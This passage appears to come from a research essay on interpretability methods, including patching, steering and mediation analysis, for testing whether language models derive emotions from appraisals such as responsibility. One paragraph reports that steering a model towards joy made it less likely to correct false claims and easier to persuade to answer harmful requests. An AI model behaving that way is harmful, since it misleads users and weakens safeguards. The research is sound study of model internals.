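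Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from a run on $x = 5$ along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which doesn't involve the third value. The hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ for the target and $(5, 0, 5)$ for the source, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and the result is $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched the third value, even though that value is still 1. This happens because the disconnected first value differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant second value.

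Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and should answer "Mary". They looked for a direction that carries the order of the two names, then patched it from sentences with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how far each patch reduced the score gap between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

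| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in the score gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the feed-forward activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

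Replacing one direction within the feed-forward activations pushed the answer towards the wrong name, even though replacing all of those activations didn't. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that was disconnected from the model's output. Removing that part shouldn't matter if the model used the direction. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal.

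### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject a direction that is plainly real. They apply it to the third hidden value in the tiny network. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

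That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because this network's output depends on only one line in the activation space, and both remainders lie along it. The tiny network is useful for explaining the mechanism, but we can't use it to check whether the test separates real directions from misleading ones.

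Wu and colleagues also argue that real representations usually vary partly in ways that later components ignore, so a disconnected part is no reason for suspicion. They regard the GPT-2 intervention, which changed 4.2% of answers, as a failure to find anything. In their original paper, Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that several components share the task, so one that closes almost half of the score gap is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

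Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is normal, but the feed-forward result is still suspicious because the effect appeared only when the researchers separated one direction from the rest of the layer.

The appraisal experiments have some protection from this problem, since both Tak and colleagues and Shou and Guan steered the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think it is less common. But steering can activate a dormant direction more easily than patching can. A patch along a purely dormant direction changes nothing, because the source and target stories have the same value there, while steering shifts that value even when the stories don't differ.

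Measuring the push in standard deviations may not reveal this. In the tiny network, activations vary a lot along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, but all the variation comes from the disconnected value. Researchers therefore need to find the part of the appraisal direction that affects the output and check whether activations vary along that part across ordinary stories.

### When a direction counts as an appraisal

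*Causal abstraction* is a framework for deciding whether part of a network plays the role of a concept. A researcher starts with a simple causal model, for example one in which pleasantness and other-agency determine the emotion, and matches each variable to a part of the network. The match is good if changing that part has the same result as changing the variable. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of tested changes for which the network and the simple model give the same result.

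Makelov and colleagues found their directions with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It trains a direction to produce the outputs that the simple model predicts. The method reached 100% accuracy in one of the original tests.

A direction can score highly without representing the named variable. Wu and colleagues warn that a search trained on a single pair of facts can find a direction that carries the source's answer and won't work on any other pair. Similarly, an "other-agency" direction trained to change answers to "anger" might represent the answer "anger" rather than other-agency. Tak and colleagues avoided this particular problem by fitting their directions to appraisal ratings rather than to the effect on the emotion answer.

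*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that interchange intervention accuracy assumes that different variables occupy separate activations. Appraisals violate this assumption if pleasantness and goal support share part of their representation.

### Several directions with the same effect

Even when a push works, other directions might have worked equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with a linear approximation. For a small push, the change in the output scores $o$ is

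$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how each score responds to each number in the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then steering with $v + v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$.

An activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, but Tak and colleagues compared only 13 scores in the emotion task. So for any one story, there are at least 2,035 independent directions in which a small change to the activation would leave all 13 scores roughly unchanged.

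The problem is less severe with more stories because $J$ differs between prompts. A vector that has no effect in a story about a funeral may have a strong effect in one about an exam. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof doesn't establish that the same $v_0$ remains ineffective across all prompts.

Their experiments are also less conclusive than they suggest. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including sentiment and politeness, and then added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector. Classifiers found that this changed the texts little, by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But next-token scores changed considerably when the researchers compared them directly, using perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vectors. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by 43.7 units and the added vector moved them by another 40.9.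 The added vector had clearly changed the model's output distribution, even if the classifiers detected little difference in the trait.

In another test, two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the texts they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations in sentiment. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as strong evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. The small difference could also mean that neither vector changed the sentiment much at that strength.

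They are still right that a change in the emotion answer doesn't by itself identify the direction the model normally uses. The case for an appraisal is stronger if its direction also predicts appraisal ratings for new events, changes the answer to "Who caused this?", and closely resembles the directions found by other extraction methods.

### Why an ablation may show no effect

A model that uses other-agency may still answer "anger" after a researcher removes the other-agency direction, because later layers may compensate for the loss. Because of this possible *self-repair*, an unchanged answer doesn't show that other-agency is unused. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that backup components in language models can become active when a researcher ablates another component.

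For example, a component might normally add 3 points to the score for "anger". If removing it causes a later component to add 2.5 points more than usual, the score falls by only 0.5, so the ablation makes an important component look almost irrelevant.

A model may also store the same information in several places. Wu and colleagues tested single attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) in layer 8 of GPT-2 for usable information about the order of the names. Each head alone had 0% accuracy, so testing only single heads would have missed the mechanism. The two most important heads together reached less than 20%, and the layer's combined attention output reached about 48%.

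Researchers often detect self-repair by holding later components at their original values during the ablation. This doesn't work well for appraisals, because an appraisal is supposed to affect the emotion through later components, and freezing them would block the effect being tested. It's better to remove the appraisal at layer 9 and measure it again at layers 10, 11 and 12. If its readout recovers, the model has probably rebuilt the appraisal from the story, and the researcher can try removing it at those layers too. Each extra removal makes the activations less natural, however, so the researcher also needs to remove random directions at the same layers as a control.

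Self-repair mainly weakens the evidence from null results. If removing an appraisal changes the emotion, as happened with jealousy in Gemma-3-12B, self-repair can't explain the change, although general disruption still might.

### Measuring the emotion

The size of an effect depends on how researchers measure it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model's probability for one of two names falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This halves the score gap between the names, but the answer stays the same. Counting changed answers would miss this shift, and it can exaggerate a small shift between nearly tied labels. Researchers should therefore also report the change in scores.

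Different tests of the same intervention can also disagree. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) tried to give Llama 3.1 8B Instruct various emotions. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about its current emotion and had GPT-4o identify the emotion in its longer answers. GPT-4o also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Target emotion in longer answers | Target emotion in multiple choice | Fluency |
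|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100.0% | 4.6 |
| Steering all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Steering all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Steering layers 16 and 17, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |

The method with the most success in longer answers also produced the least fluent text. At strength 0.55, steering all layers worked fairly well on longer answers but almost never on multiple-choice questions. An appraisal experiment that only asks the model to choose a label could therefore give a very different result from one that asks it for a paragraph about the character's feelings. The last row uses a direction from a different dataset, so the choice of layers may not explain all of its advantage.

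Model judges seem reasonably good at ranking methods. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran a smaller study with human annotators, whose scores put the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o's did, though the absolute scores differed.

Automatic ratings of text quality can be less reliable for particular emotions. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected over 7,000 ratings of steered texts from 190 people. Human and automatic quality ratings correlated at 0.776 on average, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985.

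As Diallo and colleagues steered more strongly towards anger, human ratings of anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10 on a scale from 0 to 7. The automatic classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. If they had used only the classifier, they might have concluded that their anger direction mainly produced disgust. That would be a serious error in a test of appraisal theory, which makes different predictions for anger and disgust.

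This also affects how much weight to give Jeong's results. A classifier detected the expected emotional shift in 37 of 40 cases, but it belongs to the same DistilRoBERTa family as the one Diallo and colleagues used. The classifier is a useful independent check on broad changes such as anger to joy, but it is less convincing for distinctions between negative emotions.

### Side effects on other tasks

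Steering an emotion can change behaviour that seems largely unrelated to it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering Llama towards joy made it less likely to correct false claims in users' questions, easier to persuade to answer harmful requests, and more biased on several measures. Steering it towards anger made its language more toxic but slightly improved its protection of private information, perhaps because its answers were shorter and it refused more often.

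Some of these effects might be consequences of an emotion, since anger and good moods also affect people's judgement. But they also warn researchers that a push may have changed much more than its label suggests. To check for this in an appraisal experiment, researchers can ask the steered model where the event happened, who was present, or what 17 plus 26 is. Raising other-agency shouldn't change any of these answers. If it does, the change in emotion may be part of a wider disruption, or the model may have misread the story.

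### Predicting when steering will fail

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, studied steering failures on a much larger scale. They produced 1.4 million steered texts from three small models, using 50 prompts and 150 concepts such as emojis, warnings and personas. A model judge sorted the texts into those that showed too little of the concept, those that were steered successfully, and those that were steered too strongly to be coherent.

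As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, it was only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. The best strength varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. In two of the models, directions from trained probes needed about 20 times as much strength as mean differences did. So it would be unwise to compare two appraisals, or two ways of extracting the same appraisal, at a single strength.

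Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations at up to six of the first generated tokens. Its F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was around 0.8 for familiar concepts with mean-difference steering, and around 0.7 for new ones. It recognised 87% to 93% of the cases with too much steering, but often misclassified successful steering as too little.

The direction in which the activations moved was more informative than how far they moved. One of the most useful measures was

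$$\cos(\tilde h - h,\; v)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the activation with steering, $h$ is the activation for the same tokens without it, and $v$ is the intended direction. At the steered layer, this cosine is 1 by construction if nothing else has changed. At later layers, it shows how much of the change still follows the intended direction.

The concepts didn't include appraisals, so the classifier might work less well for them. Its measures would still be easy to collect in an emotion experiment, even when the model produces only one word. A low cosine at later layers wouldn't prove that an appraisal push had failed, since the model should turn the appraisal into an emotion at some point. But if stories with wrong or incoherent answers had unusual values, researchers could use them to flag unreliable pushes in advance.

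### A checklist of controls

Random directions are the most basic control, but they can be too easy to beat. Most random vectors point in directions where activations hardly vary and the model may barely respond. A more demanding version splits the stories into two random groups and uses the difference between the groups' average activations, rescaled to the length of the appraisal push. If $m$ out of $N$ random directions have at least as large an effect as the appraisal, the p-value is

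$$p = \frac{m + 1}{N + 1}$$

With 19 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Steer with at least 99 of them at the same layer and tokens | Many have as large an effect as the appraisal |
| Placebo directions | Steer several irrelevant features, including upsetting ones such as a toothache | A placebo changes the same emotions |
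| Dose curves | Test several strengths in both directions, measured in standard deviations | The effect appears only at extreme strengths |
| Fluency | Have the steered model write a few sentences, and have people read a sample | Repetition, nonsense or a change of language |
| Unrelated tasks | Ask for simple sums and neutral facts about the story | Accuracy falls along with the change in emotion |
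| Held-out texts | Choose the layer and strength on some stories, then test on new topics | The effect shrinks sharply on the new stories |
| Several models | Repeat the experiment in different model families and sizes, with separate dose curves | The predicted pattern appears in only one model |

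## Testing whether appraisals lie on the path from event to emotion

Suppose an other-agency push passes every control on the checklist. The model now answers that someone else caused the event, its text stays fluent, and its emotion answer changes from "sadness" to "anger". This shows that the direction can change the emotion. Appraisal theory would also lead us to expect that the model normally uses the appraisal when it reads a story and names an emotion, but the push doesn't test that.

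### Four possible causal structures

Take a story in which the writer leaves a gate open and their dog runs into the road. The event, the appraisal "I caused this" and the answer "guilt" could be connected in four ways:

- **Event to appraisal to emotion.** The model works out that the writer is responsible and gets "guilt" from that.
- **Event to both separately.** The words "I left the gate open" lead to the appraisal and to "guilt" through different computations, and neither affects the other.
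- **Event to emotion to appraisal.** The model arrives at "guilt" first and infers responsibility from it.
- **Mutual influence.** A rough estimate of responsibility favours "guilt", which then strengthens the estimate of responsibility.

In a transformer, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. An appraisal and an emotion would therefore have to take turns influencing each other. For example, an appraisal at layer 8 could affect an emotion at layer 9, which could then affect the appraisal at layer 10.

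The table shows what each structure predicts if an appraisal push contains no emotion and an emotion push contains no appraisal.

| Structure | Does pushing the appraisal change the emotion? | Does holding the appraisal still weaken the event's effect on the emotion? | Does pushing the emotion change the appraisal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to appraisal to emotion | Yes | Yes, almost completely | No |
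| Event to both separately | No | No | No |
| Event to emotion to appraisal | No | No | Yes |
| Mutual influence | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A successful push is consistent with both a chain from appraisal to emotion and mutual influence between the two. It is also consistent with the other two structures if the push has a component along the emotion direction, as it may have had in Tak and colleagues' experiment.

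An intervention that changes only a model's representation of an appraisal can change its emotion answers even when the model hardly uses that appraisal normally. For example, a model might have learned that responsible people feel guilty, so strengthening its representation of self-agency makes it answer "guilt" more often. But it might still get nearly all its "guilt" answers directly from phrases such as "my fault". The intervention would show that the connection exists, but not how much the model relies on it.

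Probes also can't show whether a model uses an appraisal, because, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns, a model may not use what a probe can read. To find out, researchers need to measure how much of the *event's* effect on the emotion passes through the appraisal.

### Holding the appraisal still

Mediation analysis is designed to measure this. Vig and colleagues had already applied it to gender bias in language models by 2020. No published study appears to have applied it to appraisals and emotions, but the method would be fairly simple:

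1. Write two versions of a story that differ only in who caused the event, such as "My neighbour left the gate open, and my dog ran into the road" and "I left the gate open, and my dog ran into the road".
2. Run both versions. Record the probability of "guilt" and the self-agency readout, which should be higher in the second version.
3. Run the second version again, but set the self-agency readout to its value from the first.
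4. Measure how much of the increase in guilt remains.

The third step can use the separated direction $z$ from the steering experiments. If $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the readouts for the two versions, the change to the activation is

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}}}{\lVert z\rVert^2}\,z$$

This brings the self-agency readout back exactly to its old value and leaves the readouts of the other appraisals unchanged.

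The numbers in the next table are invented. The last row adds a fourth run, which puts the high appraisal into the story about the neighbour.

| Who left the gate open | Self-agency readout | Probability of "guilt" |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Writer | 4.2 | 0.60 |
| Writer | Held at 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Neighbour | Set to 4.2 | 0.20 |

Changing who left the gate open raises guilt from 0.10 to 0.60. Holding the appraisal at its old value limits the rise to 0.45, so 0.15 of the 0.50 increase (30%) depends on the appraisal direction. The other 0.35 reaches the answer through other paths.

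In the fourth run, raising the appraisal in the neighbour's story adds only 0.10, or 20% of the total. This estimate is lower than the other because the appraisal has a larger effect when the text also says that the writer left the gate open. Researchers should report both estimates, since neither is the one correct share.

The mediated share also depends on the scale we use. If we convert the probabilities to log-odds, guilt rises by 2.60 in total and by 2.00 with the appraisal held fixed, so the mediated share falls from 30% to 23%.

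### What the 30% would mean

The 30% is the share that passes through one direction, at the layers and tokens where the researcher holds that direction fixed. The share for the whole appraisal could be larger, because the model may represent responsibility along several directions, or later layers may rebuild it from the story. If later layers rebuild it, the researcher needs to hold it fixed at those layers too.

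Token position could matter just as much. The model might infer guilt from responsibility at the words of the story, and attention might then bring both to the last token at the same time. In that case, holding the appraisal fixed only at the last token would miss most of its effect. A thorough test would also hold it fixed at "left the gate open" and the words that follow.

The true share could also be smaller than 30%. If the self-agency direction contains some guilt, returning the readout to 1.5 removes some guilt directly. So the test still needs a direction that contains as little emotion as possible.

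Disturbing the activation in any direction could cause some of the fall from 0.60 to 0.45. If an equally large change along an irrelevant direction lowered guilt to 0.57, only 0.12 of the original 0.15 would be specific to self-agency. Researchers should also check that a real story could produce the held activation, because stories may rarely combine "I left the gate open" with "I am not responsible".

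Finally, one pair of stories isn't enough. But an average share of 30% across hundreds of pairs could mean either that every story depends partly on the appraisal or that about a third of them depend on it almost entirely. The second result would be informative because the appraisal might matter mainly in stories without a familiar phrase such as "my fault".

### The nearest existing experiment

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, came closest, although they studied blame and responsibility instead of emotion. They wrote and collected stories about harmful events and asked models to rate each person's blame or responsibility from "no" to "high". In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to strike. The general doesn't know that workers are inside one of them, but the platoon leader does and orders a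 strike on that building.

According to theories of blame, people's judgements of blame depend on earlier judgements. Yu and colleagues chose five of these: whether the person acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. They trained a probe for each, removed the part of its direction that it shared with the others, and used the resulting directions to steer five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 1B.

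Their controls were stronger than those in the appraisal experiments. They compared each push with no push, with a random direction of equal length, and with a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled probe is particularly useful because it shows what the same procedure produces when there is no real concept to find. A push passed only if it moved the judgement the predicted way relative to each of the three controls, on significantly more than half of the questions.

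At 60% of the way through the models, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, question type and dimension passed, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the final layer. Intention and duty passed at 60% and 80% depth in all five models, for both blame and responsibility, while the ability to prevent the outcome passed in only a few cases.

These results concern an earlier part of the path that appraisal theory proposes. Blaming someone else is close to the appraisal of other-agency, so Yu and colleagues tested whether a judgement such as "she meant to do it" can lead to blame. A further experiment would need to test whether blame leads to "anger". Like Tak and colleagues, Yu and colleagues tested whether pushing along a direction can change the answer, but did not measure how much of the story's normal effect passes through each direction.

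Their materials would suit that measurement well because many of their stories come from templates that vary one dimension while keeping the situation similar. Researchers could hold the readout for intention fixed while changing the act in the text from intentional to accidental. However, the models reasoned in writing before they answered, and Yu and colleagues steered only at the answer. If a model has already written "the general didn't know about the workers", the judgement is in the text, and holding a readout fixed at the last token would not remove it.

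Shu and colleagues removed sparse emotion features to see whether correct answers depended on them, and copied the same features into stories about other emotions to see whether they were enough to change the answer. Running both tests on features for responsibility would show whether the model depends on them to answer "guilt" and whether they are enough to produce that answer. The stories would have to differ only in who caused the event, because features copied from any guilt story could also carry other causes of guilt.

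### Steering the emotion and reading the appraisal

The reverse test steers the model towards an emotion and measures whether the appraisal changes. If steering towards anger makes the model judge that someone else caused the event, the emotion can affect the appraisal.

The readout needs some care. If the anger and other-agency directions overlap, a vector added at layer 9 can raise the other-agency readout at layer 11 even if no later layer responds to it. Let $\hat w$ be the anger direction at length 1, $\beta$ the push, and $v_m$ the appraisal direction at a later layer $m$. The part of the change that later layers computed is

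$$\Delta_{\text{computed}} = v_m^\top(\tilde h_m - h_m) - \beta\,v_m^\top\hat w$$

where $\tilde h_m$ and $h_m$ are the activations with and without the push. To take another invented example, suppose a push of 4 raises the other-agency readout by 1.0 point at layer 11, and $v_{11}^\top\hat w$ is 0.1. The pushed vector itself accounts for 0.4 points, which leaves 0.6 points that the layers in between added.

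The same subtraction works for an appraisal push and an emotion readout. Comparing the two results would help show whether influence runs only from appraisal to emotion or in both directions, since only the appraisal push should have a computed effect in the first case, while both pushes should have one in the second.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran something close to the reverse test. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards an emotion and had it complete descriptions of ambiguous situations, a task psychologists use to measure how mood affects interpretation. A model steered towards anger might write that a friend who didn't call back was ignoring the narrator. But GPT-4o labelled the completions by emotion, so the scores measure whether the text became angrier, not whether the model blamed someone. If people rated who was responsible in completions like these, their ratings would provide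 a reverse test without a probe for appraisals.

### Does the appraisal come first?

If appraisals lead to emotions inside a model, appraisals should be available at earlier layers than emotions. Tak and colleagues found no such order in Llama 3.2 1B, where probes for both stop improving at around layer 10.

This isn't strong evidence against a chain. Each layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, so a model could compute the appraisals and then the emotion within one or two layers. It could also have computed the appraisals at the words of the story, before any information reached the last token. The probes are also scored differently, by $R^2$ for appraisals and by accuracy on 13 labels for emotions, so there is no obvious way to tell which is more complete at a given layer.

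Probes also tend to detect easy distinctions at earlier layers than hard ones. *Whether, Not Which* used short scenes without any emotion words, such as a table set for two beside an urn. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a probe could separate emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly by layer 4 of 16. Probes for eight specific emotions, trained on texts that did contain emotion words, peaked at layer 11. This order could arise because two groups are easier to tell apart than eight, so it doesn't show that the model first appraises whether an event matters and then produces a specific emotion. The early probe might also do well even if the later computation didn't depend on what it detects.

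A fairer comparison would use the same stories and test two-way distinctions for both appraisals and emotions, such as high versus low other-agency and anger versus guilt. The result may also differ between models, as van der Ben and colleagues found for valence.

Researchers could also find the last layer at which each variable still affects the answer. They would hold the appraisal fixed from a given layer onwards, trying later and later layers until this no longer changes the answer, and then do the same for the emotion. If the appraisal leads to the emotion, which then affects the answer, the appraisal should stop mattering first. The steering results fit this, since steering the appraisal has less and less effect after layer 11 while steering the emotion keeps working. But the changing overlap between appraisal and emotion directions could produce the same pattern.

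### What changes to the text show

Changing only the text can't distinguish between the four structures, because in any of them "I left the gate open" could increase both responsibility and guilt. A change that leaves the emotion the same is sometimes more informative.

Yeo and Jaidka found such a failure in their Prisoner's Dilemma stories, where outcome and fairness affected the emotion ratings but accountability hardly did. They varied accountability by adding sentences such as "John thinks that Bill was mainly responsible". When John kept an agreement to split the prize and Bill took everything, John should have seemed angriest if he held Bill responsible, but the models' ratings did not show this.

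In a separate check, though, all four models gave appraisal ratings that matched the text, so they had registered the sentence. A model could therefore rate John as holding Bill responsible and still not use this in rating John's anger. This is a problem for the simple chain from event to appraisal to emotion, at least for responsibility in these stories.

One less damaging explanation is that Bill's betrayal already makes it obvious whom to blame, so the extra sentence may have added little. The ratings also had only three levels, from "not angry" to "very angry", so if the betrayal alone was enough for "very angry", blaming Bill couldn't raise the rating further. The sentence that should lower the rating, "John thinks that he was mainly responsible", is strange straight after Bill has broken his promise, and a model might reasonably give it little weight. A story like the one about the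 gate would be a better test, because responsibility isn't clear until the text specifies it.

When Yeo and Jaidka told the models only the character's emotion, such as anger, the models often answered that the character had cooperated and been betrayed. All four models also rated the character's goals as better met when the emotion was positive. The models can therefore infer an appraisal from an emotion word. This doesn't show that they work in that order when they read an ordinary story, because the emotion was the only information they had here.

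*CAREBench* comes closer to changing an appraisal alone because it keeps the story fixed. For this benchmark, 1,000 people described a recent emotional event and explained how much it mattered, whether they expected it, whether it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control, and who or what was responsible. They then rated 22 appraisals and reported their emotions. For 500 of the stories, five readers went through the same steps from the writer's point of view.

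The explanations can differ a lot. One person described the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother and wrote that it "didn't really help or hurt me". A reader of the same story wrote, "It hurt me as someone who I knew died."

For each appraisal, the researchers selected cases where the writer and reader rated it on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave six models the story with the writer's explanation, then the same story with the reader's explanation instead. If a model uses the appraisal, its emotion answer should move in the same direction as the difference between the two people's emotions.

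Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 9B showed moderate to strong correlations for negative emotions on most appraisals. Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, were much less sensitive to the appraisals. Yet they were almost as good at choosing negative emotions from the story alone, scoring .60 and .59, compared with .62 to .64 for the other three models.

As the researchers note, this suggests that some models rely more on associations between situations and emotions. They also acknowledge that the swap "does not prove causal reasoning". People wrote the explanations while thinking about how the event felt, so an explanation can easily reveal the emotion, and the model might be picking it up directly from the text. Swapping explanations after removing emotional words, or between people who reported the same emotion, would help check this.

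In another test, the models wrote their own explanations first and then used them to choose emotions. This generally made their answers worse for negative emotions, and GPT-5.2's score fell by about .10. The researchers noticed that the explanations often exaggerated the emotion. If a written appraisal were the same as the internal process that leads the model to an emotion, writing it down would be unlikely to make the answers this much worse. This is another reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer.

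### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over these causal structures for decades, with less control over the appraisals than researchers have in a language model. Most studies ask people to recall or imagine an event. Ira Roseman and Andreas Evdokas instead studied emotions that people felt during an experiment, in *Appraisals Cause Experienced Emotions* (2004). They varied whether an outcome involved something pleasant or unpleasant, and how certain it was, and measured emotions such as joy, relief and hope.

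Such experiments provide better evidence than correlations do, but an experimenter can change an appraisal only by changing what happens to people or what they learn about it, and that change could also affect the emotion in other ways. Rewriting a story for a language model has the same weakness. With a model, though, researchers can also change the story while holding the appraisal fixed.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. In *On the Causal Role of Appraisal in Emotion* (2013), Agnes Moors examined what it means to claim that appraisals cause emotions. Many appraisal theorists count the appraisal as one part of an emotional episode, along with bodily changes, feelings and the urge to act. On this view, an appraisal can't cause the whole episode, because it is part of it, but it can cause the other parts. For example, blaming someone can make a person want to shout at them.

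Others argue that appraisals can be *consequences* of emotions. In *Beyond Simple Pessimism*, Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards (1993) made some people sad and others angry, then asked them about ambiguous events. Angry participants were more inclined to hold other people responsible, and sad participants were more inclined to see circumstances as the cause. The equivalent test in a language model is to steer the emotion and measure the appraisal. Finding that emotions affect appraisals wouldn't rule out that appraisals also affect emotions, since each could influence the other.

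Some of the links may also be true by definition. If "guilt" means feeling bad about something one is responsible for, then finding that responsibility goes with guilt only shows what the word means.

### What a model experiment could confirm

The result most relevant to whether appraisals cause emotions is the share of the event's effect that disappears when the appraisal is held fixed. A high share, with little effect in the reverse test, would confirm that the model infers emotions in the order the theory describes. It wouldn't confirm that people's emotions arise that way, because the model could have learned this order from human writing even if people's explanations of their own emotions were wrong.

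If appraisals are parts of emotions, the two kinds of direction should overlap, and removing all emotion from the appraisal direction would make little sense. There are some signs of this overlap. When Shu and colleagues grouped the stories that activated joy features, in some models stories about achievements fell into a different group from stories about other people and shared experiences, which looks like a difference in agency within the representation of joy. On this view, a better experiment would test whether changing the appraisal changes *other* parts of the emotion, such as what the character does next. Raising self-agency should make the character more likely to apologise, and raising other-agency should make them more likely to complain.

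Measuring actions would also help with the worry about definitions. A model that says "guilt" after a self-agency push may only know what the word means. If it also predicts that the character will offer to pay the vet's bill, the push has affected something that the definition of guilt doesn't settle. (The model could of course get the action from the emotion word, so it should predict the action without naming an emotion first.)

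If appraisals are consequences of emotion, holding them fixed should leave nearly all of the increase in guilt, and increasing guilt directly should raise self-agency. If increasing self-agency also raised guilt, that would need another explanation, such as overlap between the two representations or a connection that the model doesn't use when processing ordinary stories.

### From a character's emotion to the model's own text

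All of this concerns how a model infers the emotion of someone in a story. The angry replies to good news in *Do LLMs “Feel”?* suggest that a model might write angry or apologetic replies in a completely different way.

Suppose a furious user writes that an AI assistant has deleted a week of their work. From the user's perspective, someone else caused the event, which fits anger, while the assistant caused it itself, which fits guilt or at least an apologetic tone. Because the two parties' appraisals are opposite, this case is a good test of whether a result about characters also applies to the model's own emotional text.

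A researcher would need to show that a self-agency direction found in stories about people also predicts, in new conversations, whether the assistant or someone else caused the problem. Pushing the model along this direction should make the assistant's reply more apologetic, as judged by people who don't know about the push, while an equally unpleasant push that doesn't involve self-agency should not. The mediation test should also work in conversation. The researcher changes "your update deleted my files" to "my brother deleted my files" while holding the assistant's self-agency readout constant, and raters judge how much of the change in tone remains.

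It would also help to know whether the model uses the same direction to recognise guilt in characters and to produce its own apologies. If removing the direction impairs recognition but leaves the apologies unchanged, the two behaviours have different causes. Earlier results are mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Berg and Kaiser found that steering valence during a character's experiences affected the model's choices about as much as steering it during the model's own experiences.

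Even a shared mechanism would explain only how the model produces emotional text. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Sofroniew and colleagues' findings with the effects of emotions in animals and people, which include reorganising attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. It concludes that Claude's emotion representations influence its output without this wider reorganisation. Testing an appraisal against that standard would mean checking whether pushing the appraisal changes what the model attends to and which goals it pursues over a long task, as well as the tone of its next reply.
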